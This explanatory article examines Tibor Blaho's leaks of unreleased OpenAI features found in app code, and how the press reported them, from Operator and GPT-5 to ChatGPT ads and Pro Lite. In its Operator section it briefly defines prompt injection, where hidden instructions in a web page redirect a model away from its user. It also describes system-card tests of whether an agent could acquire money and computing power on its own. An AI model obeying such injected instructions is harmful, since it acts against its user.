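# Tibor Blaho as a source for AI news and release-date speculation

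## Who Tibor Blaho is and how hidden code becomes news

Tibor Blaho is a software engineer in Vienna who posts on X as @btibor91 about artificial intelligence products, often ones their makers haven't announced. He searches the published code of apps and websites for menu labels and product names that ordinary users can't see, and posts screenshots of what he finds. He also posts summaries of announcements and other people's reporting. Technology outlets cite him by name, mostly in stories about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. People who follow AI use his posts to guess when the next model or feature will arrive.

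In *Leak*, an article for the technology site Notebookcheck, Müller (2025) calls Blaho lead engineer at AIPRM. AIPRM makes a browser extension for ChatGPT that stores and organises prompts, the instructions people type into a chatbot. The extension also includes ready-made prompts for tasks such as writing marketing emails and sales copy. AIPRM claims more than 2 million users in its Chrome Web Store listing.

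His exact title is less clear. *Tibor Blaho*, his own profile on the portfolio site Read.cv, describes him as a software developer working for LinkResearchTools GmbH and lists AIPRM as a project from 2023. LinkResearchTools sells software for search-engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher in Google. The two affiliations are compatible because Christoph C. Cemper founded both companies, according to Startups Magazine's *Christoph C. Cemper*. PromptLoop's *What Does AIPRM Do?*, a third-party directory entry, names Blaho as a co-founder of AIPRM alongside Cemper and Marian Gablovsky, but Blaho's profile doesn't make that claim. The profile is also undated, so it doesn't show whether his role changed in 2025 or 2026. His own account supports little more than describing him as a developer at Cemper's companies who has worked on AIPRM.

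That job may explain part of the habit. An extension like AIPRM's runs inside ChatGPT's web page and can break whenever OpenAI changes the page, so whoever maintains it has a practical reason to keep reading OpenAI's code. (This is an inference from the product. Blaho's profile doesn't mention it.)

In autumn 2024 his posts started to appear on Techmeme, a news aggregator that groups posts from X under the headlines they discuss. Techmeme attached them to stories about o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering; canvas, a separate ChatGPT window for editing text and code; and the analysis tool, which let Anthropic's chatbot Claude write and run code. These placements brought him attention, but they're weak evidence of foresight. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024), for instance, is dated October 3, the day the rollout started, so anyone posting about the launch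 from then on was discussing public news. Within a few months, though, outlets were writing stories with Blaho as the source.

### What the press calls him

The January 2025 stories were about Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Operator might take over your PC soon* (2025) called Blaho a software engineer "known for accurately leaking upcoming AI products". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI may be able to control your PC for you soon* calls him a software engineer who has been "rather accurate at AI product leaks". BGR's *ChatGPT’s AI-powered Operator agents may be released sooner than you think* (2025) describes him as a software engineer with a reputation for leaking, and credits that description to TechCrunch. Neither Tom's Guide nor BGR counts his hits and misses. His reputation for accuracy may well be deserved, but an outlet that repeats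 it from another hasn't checked it.

The job labels matter too, because each one suggests what he has access to. "Software engineer" is correct, but a hurried reader could take him for an engineer at OpenAI. Müller's preferred label, "developer and code leaker", is worse, because a leaker is ordinarily someone who has been let in on a secret and passes it on. AdNews' *ChatGPT testing advertising* (2025) uses "reverse engineer", which comes closer to the method, since a reverse engineer takes apart a finished product to learn how it works. TechPlugged's *Code hints that OpenAI is preparing ads for ChatGPT* describes a developer "who examined the app package", which is the clumsiest description but probably the best.

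Anyone can download that package. APKMirror, a public archive of Android apps, keeps old and new versions of ChatGPT. APKMirror's *ChatGPT 1.0.0028* (2023) lists a test version, 1.2025.280, which was uploaded on October 10, 2025 and had 603 downloads. Blaho may have contacts inside OpenAI, but he wouldn't need them to find what he does in app files.

### Why unannounced features sit in public files

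Companies publish evidence of their own plans mostly as a side effect of how they deliver software. App stores review new versions before distributing them, and phones can take anywhere from hours to weeks to install them. A company that wants a feature to work for everybody on launch day therefore has to put the code on people's phones beforehand and keep it switched off.

The switch is a feature flag. When the app starts, it downloads a list of the features to show for this account from the company's server and hides the rest. Engineers can then turn a feature on for their own staff, later for one user in a hundred, and off again if something breaks, without publishing a new version. Users see the last stage of this, when a feature reaches some of them before others and two people with the same version of the app can have different features. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October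 20, 2026, for example, introduce locked chats, which hide selected conversations behind a PIN, as "rolling out gradually" on the web, on phones and in the desktop app.

Beta builds, which testers get before the general public, can give outsiders an even earlier look at unreleased features. They are meant to catch faults early, so they tend to contain the newest and least finished work. Websites can also reveal features before release. A company can load a page onto its server days before linking to it, and the code that a site sends to a visitor's browser may include text for features that visitor can't use. Part of Blaho's Operator material of January 2025 came from OpenAI's website, where, according to Dataconomy, he noted references to the product that weren't yet publicly visible.

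Code names partly conceal what they refer to. Someone who finds "Calpico", also the name of a Japanese soft drink, in a list of labels has to read the labels around it to understand what it means.

### From an app update to a headline

For an Android app, the chain starts when OpenAI issues a new beta build and a copy reaches an archive such as APKMirror. The version numbers appear to contain the year and the day of the year, which would make 1.2025.280 a build of October 7, three days before its upload. The two earlier builds on APKMirror's list end in 273 and 266, so OpenAI seems to have been making one a week. By the same count, the build in which Blaho found advertising labels, 1.2025.329, would date from November 25, 2025. He posted about it on November 29.

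The next step is the teardown, in which someone unpacks the app file and reads its contents. An Android app is a compressed archive, and free tools can open it and turn much of the program back into something a developer can follow. Much of the text meant for the screen is stored in a table, where each piece, called a code string, sits next to an internal name. Reading every string each week would be tedious, so people usually extract the table from the previous build as well, compare the two, and read only the new lines. A patient person can sometimes also force the app to display a hidden screen, which makes a better picture than a list of labels.

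Blaho then posts the finding on X as a screenshot with a sentence or two of explanation. If the post names the app and the version, other developers can download the same file and check the finding. This is an advantage over a rumour from an anonymous employee, which outsiders can't test.

Reporters pick up Blaho's posts quickly. Müller and AdNews both published on December 1, two days after the advertising post. Other articles then draw on the first ones and introduce small errors. The Operator labels in the Mac app were "Toggle Operator" and "Force Quit Operator", but BGR wrote the second as "Force Quite Operator".

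A typo is harmless, but articles also mix the code with material from elsewhere, which is a larger problem. Blaho's Operator post of January 19, 2025 gave no release date. Tom's Guide and BGR both combined it with earlier press reports of a January launch, and BGR wrote that the leaks "support those claims". OpenAI did release Operator on January 23, but the labels Blaho found were only evidence that the product existed in some form. Someone who read three or four such articles that week might have thought the evidence was growing, when each article relied on the same few finds and the same earlier rumour.

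### What a code string can prove

If a string is in a file the company published, someone there almost certainly put it in, so the company had at least named the feature and probably begun to build it. More text can support further conclusions, and the Calpico strings are a fairly strong case. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Android Beta Points to Built-In DMs and Group Chats* reports that Blaho found references to direct messages and "Calpico Rooms" in two successive builds, 1.2025.273 and 1.2025.280. Around them were strings for invite links, blocking an account, notifications, and a setting for whether the assistant replies automatically. People in a room could also choose the assistant's name and personality. It's hard to see why anyone would write all that for a feature nobody was designing, and the second build suggests work was continuing.

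Finished text written for users is probably better evidence of a coming release than internal names are. In March 2026, judging by the version number, the news site Android Authority found the line "Video in ChatGPT is here" in build 1.2026.076 of the ChatGPT Android app. A company has little use for that sentence until the feature is nearly ready. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Android Code Hints at Incoming AI Video Generation* repeats the reporters' view that such text often appears close to release, but notes that nobody had confirmed any timing. The view is plausible, but no figure is given for how often this happens. The strings also didn't mention Sora, OpenAI's video model, so they didn't show which model would make the videos.

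A string can't show when a product will be released. The lag between a post about an unreleased product and its public release was four days for the Operator labels, but nothing in the labels indicated whether to expect four days or four months. A string also can't show that the company has decided to release anything. Teams sometimes build features, test them on colleagues and drop them, and the leftover text can stay in the app long afterwards because removing it is nobody's priority. Strings are also unreliable evidence of prices, because a company can set or change prices on its servers shortly before launch, and a price in the code may be a placeholder.

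Hidden code can leave even what a product does unclear. Two menu labels for shortcuts in a Mac app led Tom's Guide to expect an agent that would operate the user's own computer, and to plead with OpenAI not to leave out Windows. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described a product that used its own browser and was available only to Pro subscribers in the United States. The Tom's Guide writer had acknowledged "putting pieces together", and the guess was reasonable, but it was based on very little evidence.

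AdNews and Müller interpreted the advertising strings quite differently on the same day. AdNews reported that OpenAI was testing advertising in the next version of the Android app. Müller wrote that the code showed only "technical groundwork" and that it remained uncertain whether OpenAI would go ahead. The strings support Müller's interpretation, because a test means that OpenAI is showing somebody advertisements, and the phrase "search ads carousel" in a beta build doesn't establish that.

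A missing string proves even less. A company can add a new model to a chatbot on its servers without changing the app, in which case a teardown would find nothing the day before the launch.

### Finds, confirmations and summaries

All of this applies to Blaho's posts about code, but he also writes other kinds. The Calpico post is an original find, in which he reports something he located himself. The Operator post of January 19 is a confirmation. It opens with the word "Confirmed", includes a link, and says he checked what someone else had found first. His summary posts condense other people's announcements, articles, interviews or question sessions, and include digests of reporting by The Information, a subscription news site.

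News articles tend to omit these differences. Tom's Guide embedded the January post, which included the word "Confirmed," but wrote that Blaho had "found" the signs of Operator. Confirmation is useful because screenshots are easy to fake, and a second person opening the same app is a decent safeguard. But when an article reports a confirmation as a discovery, the first finder loses the credit, and a reader who sees both posts may count one discovery twice.

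The confusion is more serious with summaries. AdNews quoted Blaho as the source for the statement that OpenAI was "considering whether ChatGPT could show ads based on its memory", meaning the details it keeps about each user. App files don't show what executives are considering. The sentence reads like a line from one of his digests of The Information, which AdNews cites in the same article for a figure on former Meta employees at OpenAI. If so, AdNews credited a reporter's account of private deliberations to Blaho, who takes apart Android apps. Readers can check for an app name and version number in the original post. If a post has neither, and cites no web page as evidence, its claim probably came from someone else's reporting, and that report is the better source.

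## January to August 2025: guessing when Operator and GPT-5 would arrive

When Blaho posted about Operator on January 19, 2025, its likely release month had been public since the previous autumn. In a story TechCentral republished on November 14, 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's leaders had told a staff meeting they planned to release the agent in January. They would release it as a research preview (an early version for a limited group of users) and through the company's API, which lets outside developers build on its models. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the agent closest to completion would carry out tasks in a web browser.

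The Information also reported, on January 7, that Operator could launch that month, and attributed an apparent delay to worries about prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024). In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them instead of its user's. By January 22 The Information was reporting a launch later that week, and OpenAI released Operator the next day.

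### Who saw the Mac shortcuts first

Blaho probably wasn't the first to see the hidden shortcuts in the ChatGPT Mac app. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI's Operator set to bring autonomous AI tasks to ChatGPT macOS app* reproduces a January 19 post by an X user called M1, who wrote that Operator was "real", that it was coming in the Mac app, and that people would be able to set a shortcut for toggling it. Blaho's "Confirmed" post went up the same day. It includes a shortened link that doesn't show its destination but probably leads to M1's post, which describes the same shortcut in the same app. If so, M1 found the shortcut and Blaho checked it, adding the "Force Quit" label that M1's text hadn't mentioned. TechRadar's *OpenAI Operator leak suggests it's coming to the ChatGPT Mac app soon* and Tom's Guide still credited Blaho with the discovery.

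The shortcuts were real, but people drew the wrong conclusions from them about the product. TechRadar expected Operator to arrive in the Mac app, and TestingCatalog wrote that the agent seemed to use the Mac's accessibility features to interact with what was on the screen. On January 23 OpenAI instead opened a website, operator.chatgpt.com, where the agent worked in its own browser. Bloomberg's source had been closer in November, though Bloomberg was wrong about the API. At launch, OpenAI said only that it planned to offer the underlying model to developers "soon".

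The Mac app didn't get an agent until July. OpenAI built Operator into ChatGPT that month under the name ChatGPT agent, and the following week 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT Agent now available on the Mac app* reported that Mac users could start it by typing a command or clicking a button. The lag after Blaho's post was therefore four days if measured to Operator's release, or about six months if measured to the arrival of an agent in the Mac app, where he saw the labels.

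### The unpublished tables

On January 20 Blaho posted that OpenAI's website already contained references to an "Operator System Card Table", an "Operator Research Eval Table" and an "Operator Refusal Rate Table". He seems to have found these himself. He included a preview, and said the tables compared OpenAI's agent with rivals from Anthropic and Google.

BGR printed some of the figures the next day, with a warning that they weren't official and might be wrong. Those that can be compared directly with OpenAI's launch documents were right:

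| Measure | BGR, January 21 | OpenAI, January 23 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, a test of controlling a whole operating system | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| The same test, done by people | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Signing up with a cloud provider and starting a virtual machine | 60% | 60% |
| Creating a Bitcoin wallet | 10% | 10% |

The first two official figures are from OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which describes the model behind Operator, and the other two are from its *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product. BGR's claim that Operator outperformed humans on WebVoyager, a test on live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps, is harder to check because OpenAI published a score of 87% for its model and left the human column blank. The draft may have included a human score that OpenAI later removed, or BGR may have misread the table.

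The numbers were correct but misleading without the text around them. BGR presented the cloud and Bitcoin tasks as things a human could do easily and Operator couldn't. In the system card, they are part of a safety test of whether the model could acquire money and computing power by itself, so a low score is reassuring. OpenAI ran each task ten times, so 60% and 10% mean six successes and one. It said the agent failed because it tended to read long strings, such as wallet addresses, off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and got characters wrong. GPT-4o, the older model on which OpenAI built Operator, created the wallet 86% of the time, so the difficulty was largely in using a screen and a mouse.

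TechRadar knew only the name of the third table and wrongly suggested that a "refusal rate" might mean Operator often failed to do what people asked. In the system card, a refusal means the agent turned down a harmful request, and OpenAI reported the 97% refusal rate on one internal test as a good result.

### What this added to a date already reported

The two posts deserve different weights. A hidden label can appear three months before a launch as easily as three days before, so finding one in January did little to show whether the launch would come in January or April. It did make it less likely that OpenAI had dropped or renamed the project, which was useful to know because Bloomberg had described the product only by a code name.

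The tables were better evidence about timing than the labels, though TechRadar gave the labels more space. A company has little reason to prepare system card tables for its website until it has run the tests and begun to assemble the launch pages. Someone who saw the tables on January 20 could reasonably have moved from "probably this month" to "probably in the next week or two". They could also have been wrong, since a page can stay on a server for a long time while lawyers or safety staff argue about it.

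Even the tables, though, gave less precise timing than The Information's report of January 22. Blaho did publish the correct benchmark scores three days early, which the reporters had not.

### April 2025: o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1

The pattern in April was similar but faster. OpenAI had planned not to release o3, one of its reasoning models, separately. On April 4 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a "change of plans". He wrote that o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, would come out "probably in a couple of weeks", and GPT-5 "in a few months". Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, recorded the post.

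Six days later Blaho posted that OpenAI had put up a new version of the ChatGPT website just after midnight in San Francisco, and that it mentioned "o4-mini", "o4-mini-high" and "o3". TestingCatalog's *Upcoming o4-mini and o3 models hint at next phase* reproduced the post and set it beside Altman's timetable. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on April 16 (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, Fortune), twelve days after Altman's post and six after Blaho's. Blaho's find added the name "o4-mini-high", which Altman hadn't mentioned, and a sign that work on the website had begun.

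GPT-4.1 is a clearer example of a confirmation. The Verge, a technology news site, reported on April 10 that OpenAI was preparing a model of that name. Blaho wrote the next day that he hadn't seen the name anywhere else, then offered artwork for model pages on OpenAI's developer site, which he called "undeniable confirmation". Like the Operator tables, artwork for a product page comes late in preparing a launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14.

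The credit for these finds also got muddled. Times of Ahmedabad (2025), a blog that reposts news, says The Verge pointed readers to a post in which Blaho reported finding GPT-4.1. That can't be quite right, because in his April 11 post Blaho treats The Verge's article as the only earlier mention of GPT-4.1. The Verge more likely pointed to his April 10 post about o3 and o4-mini, in which case he would have been a source for part of its story and checked the rest.

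### GPT-5 and the biosecurity benchmark

The best-known GPT-5 find came from outside OpenAI's apps. On July 19, 2025, people on X began to share the name "gpt-5-reasoning-alpha-2025-07-13". TestingCatalog traced it to a proposed code change in a biosecurity benchmark's public repository, an online folder that keeps a project's code and its history. TestingCatalog described the benchmark as a test of how well AI models can identify and counter threats from viruses made in laboratories. Somebody working on the test had apparently typed the unreleased model's name into the proposed change.

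TestingCatalog credited the tip to an X user called swishfever. BGR's *ChatGPT's Next Big Upgrade Is Coming Soon* credited Blaho, who "found evidence of GPT-5 being tested in the wild", and didn't mention the repository. BGR's version of the name begins with "openai/", a prefix testing software commonly uses to specify whose model to call, so Blaho's material probably came from the same code. Swishfever has the better claim to finding it, since TestingCatalog says both where the name was and who pointed it out. However, two people can search the same public site on the same day, and swishfever may have got the tip from someone else. BGR's article is still weak evidence that Blaho found the name first.

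OpenAI often puts dates in the names of model versions, so a version from July 13 probably existed, and someone was running it through a safety-related test. TestingCatalog took this to mean that OpenAI was using the model internally for biosecurity research. That is possible, but the name doesn't establish it, and an outside group with early access could have left the same trace. OpenAI had tested Operator for biological risks before releasing it, so this test might suggest that a launch was weeks rather than many months away. The word "alpha" suggested a later launch, since developers generally use it for early versions.

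However, people could also learn from OpenAI itself that GPT-5 was close. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote on the same day that the company was releasing it "soon" (Blaho shared that remark too), and OpenAI's own account repeated it within hours.

Other sources gave more precise dates. In late July, Tom Warren of The Verge reported an early August launch and listed three versions of the model, according to The Decoder's *Reports say GPT-5 could arrive in August with improvements in coding*. On July 29 Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, posted that GPT-5 was coming "next week". BGR's *GPT-5 Launch Might Be Imminent* reports that Das relied on an anonymous source who had supplied "reasonable proof". Both predictions were right, as OpenAI released the model on August 7, the same day it published the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

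TestingCatalog had finds of its own, separate from Blaho's. It reported that Microsoft was preparing a "Smart Mode" for its Copilot assistant that would use GPT-5, and on July 30 it posted that a settings file in the ChatGPT Mac app named "GPT-5 Auto" and "GPT-5 Reasoning". These labels told readers something about the design. GPT-5 turned out to be a quick model and a slower reasoning model, with a router that chooses between them, and "Auto" fits that well. (Altman had already described the general idea.)

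On the same day, TestingCatalog posted that there was a "high chance" of a release on August 5, because the 5 in the date matched the 5 in GPT-5, YouTubers were scheduling livestreams about the model, and Google had an event in Tokyo that day. None of these reasons came from the code. The livestreams may not have been independent evidence, since YouTubers read the same rumours as everyone else. The guess missed by only two days, but The Verge had already narrowed the choice to early August. In its accompanying article, TestingCatalog gave a more cautious estimate of the next two weeks.

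In the last leak, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, knew about GPT-5 in advance and accidentally published a detailed blog post describing it and four variants, then withdrew the post. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT-5 leaks, hinting at better math and coding abilities* (2025) reported the leak on August 7, by which time there was almost nothing left to predict.

### Is he accurate?

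A comparison of the timing that each source gave before these releases shows how little of it came from code:

| Release | Source | Timing given | Days before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 23 | Bloomberg | January | 70 |
| | The Information, January 7 | That month | 16 |
| | Blaho, January 19 | None | 4 |
| | The Information, January 22 | That week | 1 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 16 | Altman | "Probably in a couple of weeks" | 12 |
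| | Blaho | None | 6 |
| GPT-5, August 7 | swishfever and Blaho | None | 19 |
| | The Verge | Early August | About 14 |
| | Das | The following week | 9 |
| | TestingCatalog | August 5 | 8 |

The people who got the timing right either ran the company or had spoken to somebody who knew its plans. Blaho's posts, as the press quoted them, named no release dates, and readers and reporters supplied the dates themselves. It is therefore odd to call him accurate about timing, which matters most to people guessing at dates.

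These months provide good evidence that Blaho is accurate in the sense that his screenshots show what is really there. M1 had independently posted the Mac shortcut, the Operator scores matched to the decimal, and OpenAI released all the models he named in April. He deserves some credit for this, but any honest and careful person with the right tools should meet that standard nearly every time.

Press accounts support the claim that Blaho's finds go on to be released less well than they seem to. BGR had earlier cited TechCrunch for his reputation, but by July it was writing in its own voice that he "routinely discovers information about unreleased AI models". Its example was the GPT-5 name, which TestingCatalog had credited to someone else. "Routinely" may be fair, but it only describes how often he finds things. To judge the claim, a reader would also need to know how many of those things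 never appeared.

Outlets have little occasion to count the finds that never led to a launch. Reporters write about a string when readers already want the product, and by then other reporting often says it is coming. Operator had been in the news for two months and GPT-5 for much longer. A label for an obscure minor setting is less likely to get an article and probably more likely to disappear. Articles about a launch can also recall who predicted it, but when a company quietly drops a feature, there is no launch day on which to report that it didn't arrive. If the find had no date attached, there is also no missed deadline to report.

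Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a person posts 100 finds in a year, and companies eventually release 60 of them. The press covers 20 of the 100, mostly the famous ones, and 18 of those 20 are released. Someone who follows the news sees a 90% success rate, though nobody has lied or made a mistake. The true rate is 60%, and for the 80 finds without an article it's only a little over half. Blaho's own rate could be much higher or lower than 60%. The Operator, April and GPT-5 cases can't settle it, because they are well documented as a result of the products' fame.

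A proper count would start from his posts rather than from articles about them. Someone would list every original find over, say, six months, leave out confirmations and anything the company had already announced, and check each one a year later. The rules would have to be fixed before looking at the outcomes, because the hard cases could change the result a good deal. For example, a generous scorer would count the Mac shortcuts as a hit in January, with a lag of four days, because Operator launched on the web then. A stricter scorer might count them as a hit only in July, when an agent reached the Mac app under another name and with different controls, or might record a miss.

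## November 2025 to December 2026: advertising in ChatGPT and later finds

The advertising strings that Blaho posted on November 29, 2025 are a better test of his finds than Operator or GPT-5, because nobody had published a launch date. People already expected ads, though. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads* traces how OpenAI's position changed over the previous year. In late 2024 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said there were "no active plans" for advertising, and Altman called it a "last resort". Early in 2025 leaked internal forecasts projected $1 billion in revenue from "free user monetization" for 2026, and by the middle of the year OpenAI was hiring people to build an advertising platform. Someone who had followed this could have guessed "some time in 2026" without examining the app.

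The strings also showed that the work had reached the phone app. Blaho quoted four phrases from build 1.2025.329: "ads feature", "bazaar content", "search ad" and "search ads carousel" (a carousel is a row of cards that users swipe through). Android Central's *ChatGPT for Android is about to be low-key flooded with ads* lists a few more, including "AdTarget" and "ApiAdTarget". These look like programmers' names for parts of the code. None was a finished sentence for users, such as the "Video in ChatGPT is here" line from the following March, so the strings were fair evidence of work in progress but gave little reason to expect an imminent launch.

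### The follow-up post

Blaho gave his interpretation in a second post, which the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks reproduces at length in *ChatGPT is getting ready to serve you ads (for real this time)* (2025). He called the references "the first clear hint that this is now in active development". He wrote, "My guess is that ads will start around search, shopping and recommendation answers", probably as marketplace-style product cards, and "not inside every normal chat". He pointed out that Google and Microsoft already showed ads in AI answers, and that the AI search engine Perplexity put sponsored follow-up questions beside its own. He thought advertising could pay for more generous free use while paid plans stayed free of ads.

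Only the remark about active development is based mainly on the app file. The rest is one informed person's opinion, and he called the central part a guess.

Many articles took their context from this post, and some kept the label. Hello Partner, an affiliate marketing site, writes in *OpenAI Experiments with Marketplace Ads in ChatGPT* (2025) that Blaho "theorises" about product cards. It also says, without giving a source, that he checks ChatGPT for changes to keep AIPRM's extension working, which supports the motive his job suggests.

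TestingCatalog's *OpenAI plants testing ads in ChatGPT Android app* omits the label and Blaho's name. It covers the same points as his post in the same order: ads in search, shopping and recommendations but not in every conversation, then marketplace cards, then Google, Copilot and Perplexity, then the cost of free users. The article is undated, so it could in principle have come before his post. But it says Perplexity "is also cited as an example" without identifying who cited it, and Blaho's post is the obvious candidate.

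Search Engine Land then credited TestingCatalog with spotting the strings, and wrote that they might suggest a system "likely focused on search, shopping, and product recommendation requests". By then, Blaho's guess was being presented as something the code seemed to show. A reader who saw the claim in all three places would probably have been reading Blaho's opinion each time.

### What the outlets checked

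Android Authority's *ChatGPT may not stay ad-free for much longer* (2025) was the most careful about the evidence. It described the screenshot as "allegedly" from the beta build and said that the site hadn't verified the strings itself. Android Authority regularly takes apps apart and could have checked, so it deserves credit for admitting this. TestingCatalog's wording implies that someone there analysed the file, but TestingCatalog lists only the four phrases from Blaho's post, in the same order.

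*Leak confirms OpenAI is preparing ads on ChatGPT for public roll out*, from the computer security news site BleepingComputer, is at the other extreme. The article opens by saying that OpenAI "is now internally testing" ads, and its only evidence is Blaho's post. The word "confirms" in the headline was wrong, because nobody at OpenAI had confirmed anything and BleepingComputer didn't describe a second check of the file.

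The headline was still influential. On November 30 Business Today's *Code leak in ChatGPT beta hints at OpenAI's first steps* (2025) relied on BleepingComputer, left out Blaho's name, and added that "other reports corroborated the findings". If those reports drew on the same post, they were not independent corroboration. TechRadar's *Brace yourself, ChatGPT fans* also got Blaho's findings from BleepingComputer, but called the story a rumour and said that the timing and form of the ads were unclear. Coverage on the discussion site Slashdot was better still. *Is OpenAI Preparing to Bring Ads to ChatGPT?* (2025) turned the headline into a question and gave Blaho's full name, and a commenter objected that "people just found some strings".

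Android Central credited Notebookcheck for the story. Müller had ended the Notebookcheck article by saying that a launch remained uncertain, but Android Central's headline described the app as "about to be low-key flooded with ads". SBC News' *Leak reveals ads could be coming to ChatGPT* (2025) named Blaho but gave the wrong build number, 1.2025.3200, which could mislead anyone checking the find.

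Outlets also supplied dates. Shopifreaks reported speculation that ads might come "as early as its next public app release". CPO Magazine's *Internal Leaks Indicate ChatGPT Ads Could Arrive in 2026* correctly suggested the first or second quarter of 2026. The strings Blaho quoted contain no dates, so CPO Magazine's estimate must have come from another source or from its own reasoning.

### The Peloton prompt

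On December 1, Yuchen Jin posted a screenshot on X of a ChatGPT answer with a picture of a water bottle and the words "Find a fitness class" and "Connect Peloton" below it. Jin had asked about Elon Musk's appearance on a podcast. "Wow, ChatGPT is already showing ads?" he wrote. The post had more than 480,000 views when BGR published *ChatGPT Doesn't Have Ads*. Android Authority put the screenshot directly after Blaho's strings and said it might be the "first bit of evidence".

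The prompt Jin saw was a poor match for the strings even before OpenAI replied. The strings mentioned search ads and carousels, but this was a single suggestion to connect an app, in a conversation about a podcast. Jin also reportedly paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, and nearly everyone, including Blaho, expected OpenAI not to show ads to subscribers like him.

The same day, OpenAI's Daniel McAuley told another user who had flagged the prompt, "This is not an ad (there's no financial component)," in a reply that TechSpot reproduces. He said it was a suggestion to install Peloton's app, and that its irrelevance made for a "bad/confusing experience". The suggestions were part of a platform for outside apps that OpenAI had opened in October, and other users had complained of being pushed towards Spotify.

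Five days later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that there were "no live tests for ads" and that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads". But Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that "we fell short" and that the company had turned the suggestions off, according to Startup Daily.

McAuley's definition is narrow, and people who pay to avoid promotions may not care whether Peloton paid for this one. But it is enough to show that the screenshot didn't support Blaho's find, because the prompt came from a different feature that happened to annoy people in the same week. CPO Magazine nevertheless wrote that the prompts had "seemingly confirmed" the leak.

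Turley's statement didn't contradict the strings either, since a feature flag could have kept the advertising code switched off, but it ruled out the stronger claim that ads were already running for the public. He added a sentence beginning "If we do pursue ads", and OpenAI announced them less than six weeks later. The strings were a better guide to whether ads were coming than any doubt suggested by that "if".

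### From strings to sponsored enchiladas

On December 2, three days after Blaho's post, OpenAI issued an internal "code red", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. EMARKETER's *Did a phantom Peloton ad just preview the future of ChatGPT advertising?* reports that Altman paused work on ads and other services so that staff could improve ChatGPT in response to Google's Gemini 3. No teardown could have revealed this change to the schedule. It's hard to tell how long it delayed the ads, because OpenAI hadn't published a date.

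OpenAI announced its advertising plans on January 16, 2026, 48 days after Blaho's post. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) said that a test would start "in the coming weeks" for adults in the United States. The test started on February 9, 72 days after the post, compared with a lag of four days for Operator.

The lag also depends on where the reader lives. In updates to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said on March 26 that it would expand the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the coming weeks, and on May 7 that the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea would follow. For readers in the United Kingdom, the lag was more than five months.

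The product resembled the strings and Blaho's guess in outline but differed in several details:

| | Strings and Blaho's guess, November 2025 | OpenAI's test, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where ads appear | Search, shopping and recommendation answers | Below answers, when an ad fits the conversation |
| Form | A carousel, with marketplace-style product cards | A labelled card for one product or business in OpenAI's examples |
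| Who sees them | Free users, with paid plans ad-free | Free users and subscribers to Go, an $8 monthly plan |

The biggest difference concerns search. Two of the four phrases contained the word "search", and BleepingComputer had concluded that ads would at first be "limited to the search experience only". OpenAI instead matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Its examples were ordinary chats in which someone planning a potluck saw an ad for an enchilada kit and someone asking about Santa Fe saw one for desert cottages.

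Blaho's wording was looser than BleepingComputer's, and recipes could generously be counted as "recommendation answers". His prediction of "not inside every normal chat" was also correct, but it was so loose that it was hard to get wrong. Ads appear only when something relevant is available, and never near health, mental health or politics.

The carousel is harder to assess. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to start testing ChatGPT ads across free, Go tiers* (2026) describes the format OpenAI previewed as a carousel of products, which would match the find exactly. But OpenAI's own description of the picture mentions a single bottle of hot sauce from a fictional grocer. According to the February text, the most relevant ad appears "first" when several advertisers compete, so others may follow it. "Bazaar" doesn't appear in either announcement. It may be an internal name for the whole system or for an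 unreleased part of it.

Blaho was partly wrong about paid plans, as were Müller and most others who guessed. OpenAI kept ads out of Plus, Pro and its business plans but put them in Go. Go only became available in the United States on the day of the announcement, which may be why so few people thought of it.

His point about money was better. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, so OpenAI is quite openly trading advertising for usage. (Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that Go subscribers have this option too, but OpenAI's own text mentions only the free tier.)

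### Pro Lite

The best-documented finds of 2026 date from January and February. On February 21 Blaho posted that a new plan called ChatGPT Pro Lite would cost $100 a month, placing it between Plus at $20 and Pro at $200. His evidence included a checkout page, though he warned that its description was "likely still a work in progress". Neowin's *ChatGPT might launch a new mid-tier plan that costs $100/month* reports that the page offered unlimited use of OpenAI's top models, and that code Blaho found suggested three to five times the Plus allowance for the models that reason longest.

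OpenAI launched a $100 plan on April 9, as Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Courts ‘Vibe Coders’ With New $100 ChatGPT Plan* (2026). The launch came 47 days after the find, and the price matched, so it hadn't been a placeholder. A checkout page is a better source for a price than a label deep in an app, because customers pay through it.

OpenAI didn't keep the name. It sold the plan as a cheaper tier of Pro, and its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* now lists it as Pro 100. The main selling point had also become Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Android Authority's *ChatGPT just got a 50% cheaper Pro plan* gives the coding limits as five times those of Plus. That equals the top of Blaho's range, though his was for a different allowance.

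Engadget's *OpenAI has a new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan* notes that users had been asking for such a plan on OpenAI's forums for some time. But a page with a price on it is much more informative than a forum request. Pro Lite was probably the most useful of these finds for readers, since it gave anyone about to pay $200 in late February a decent reason to wait.

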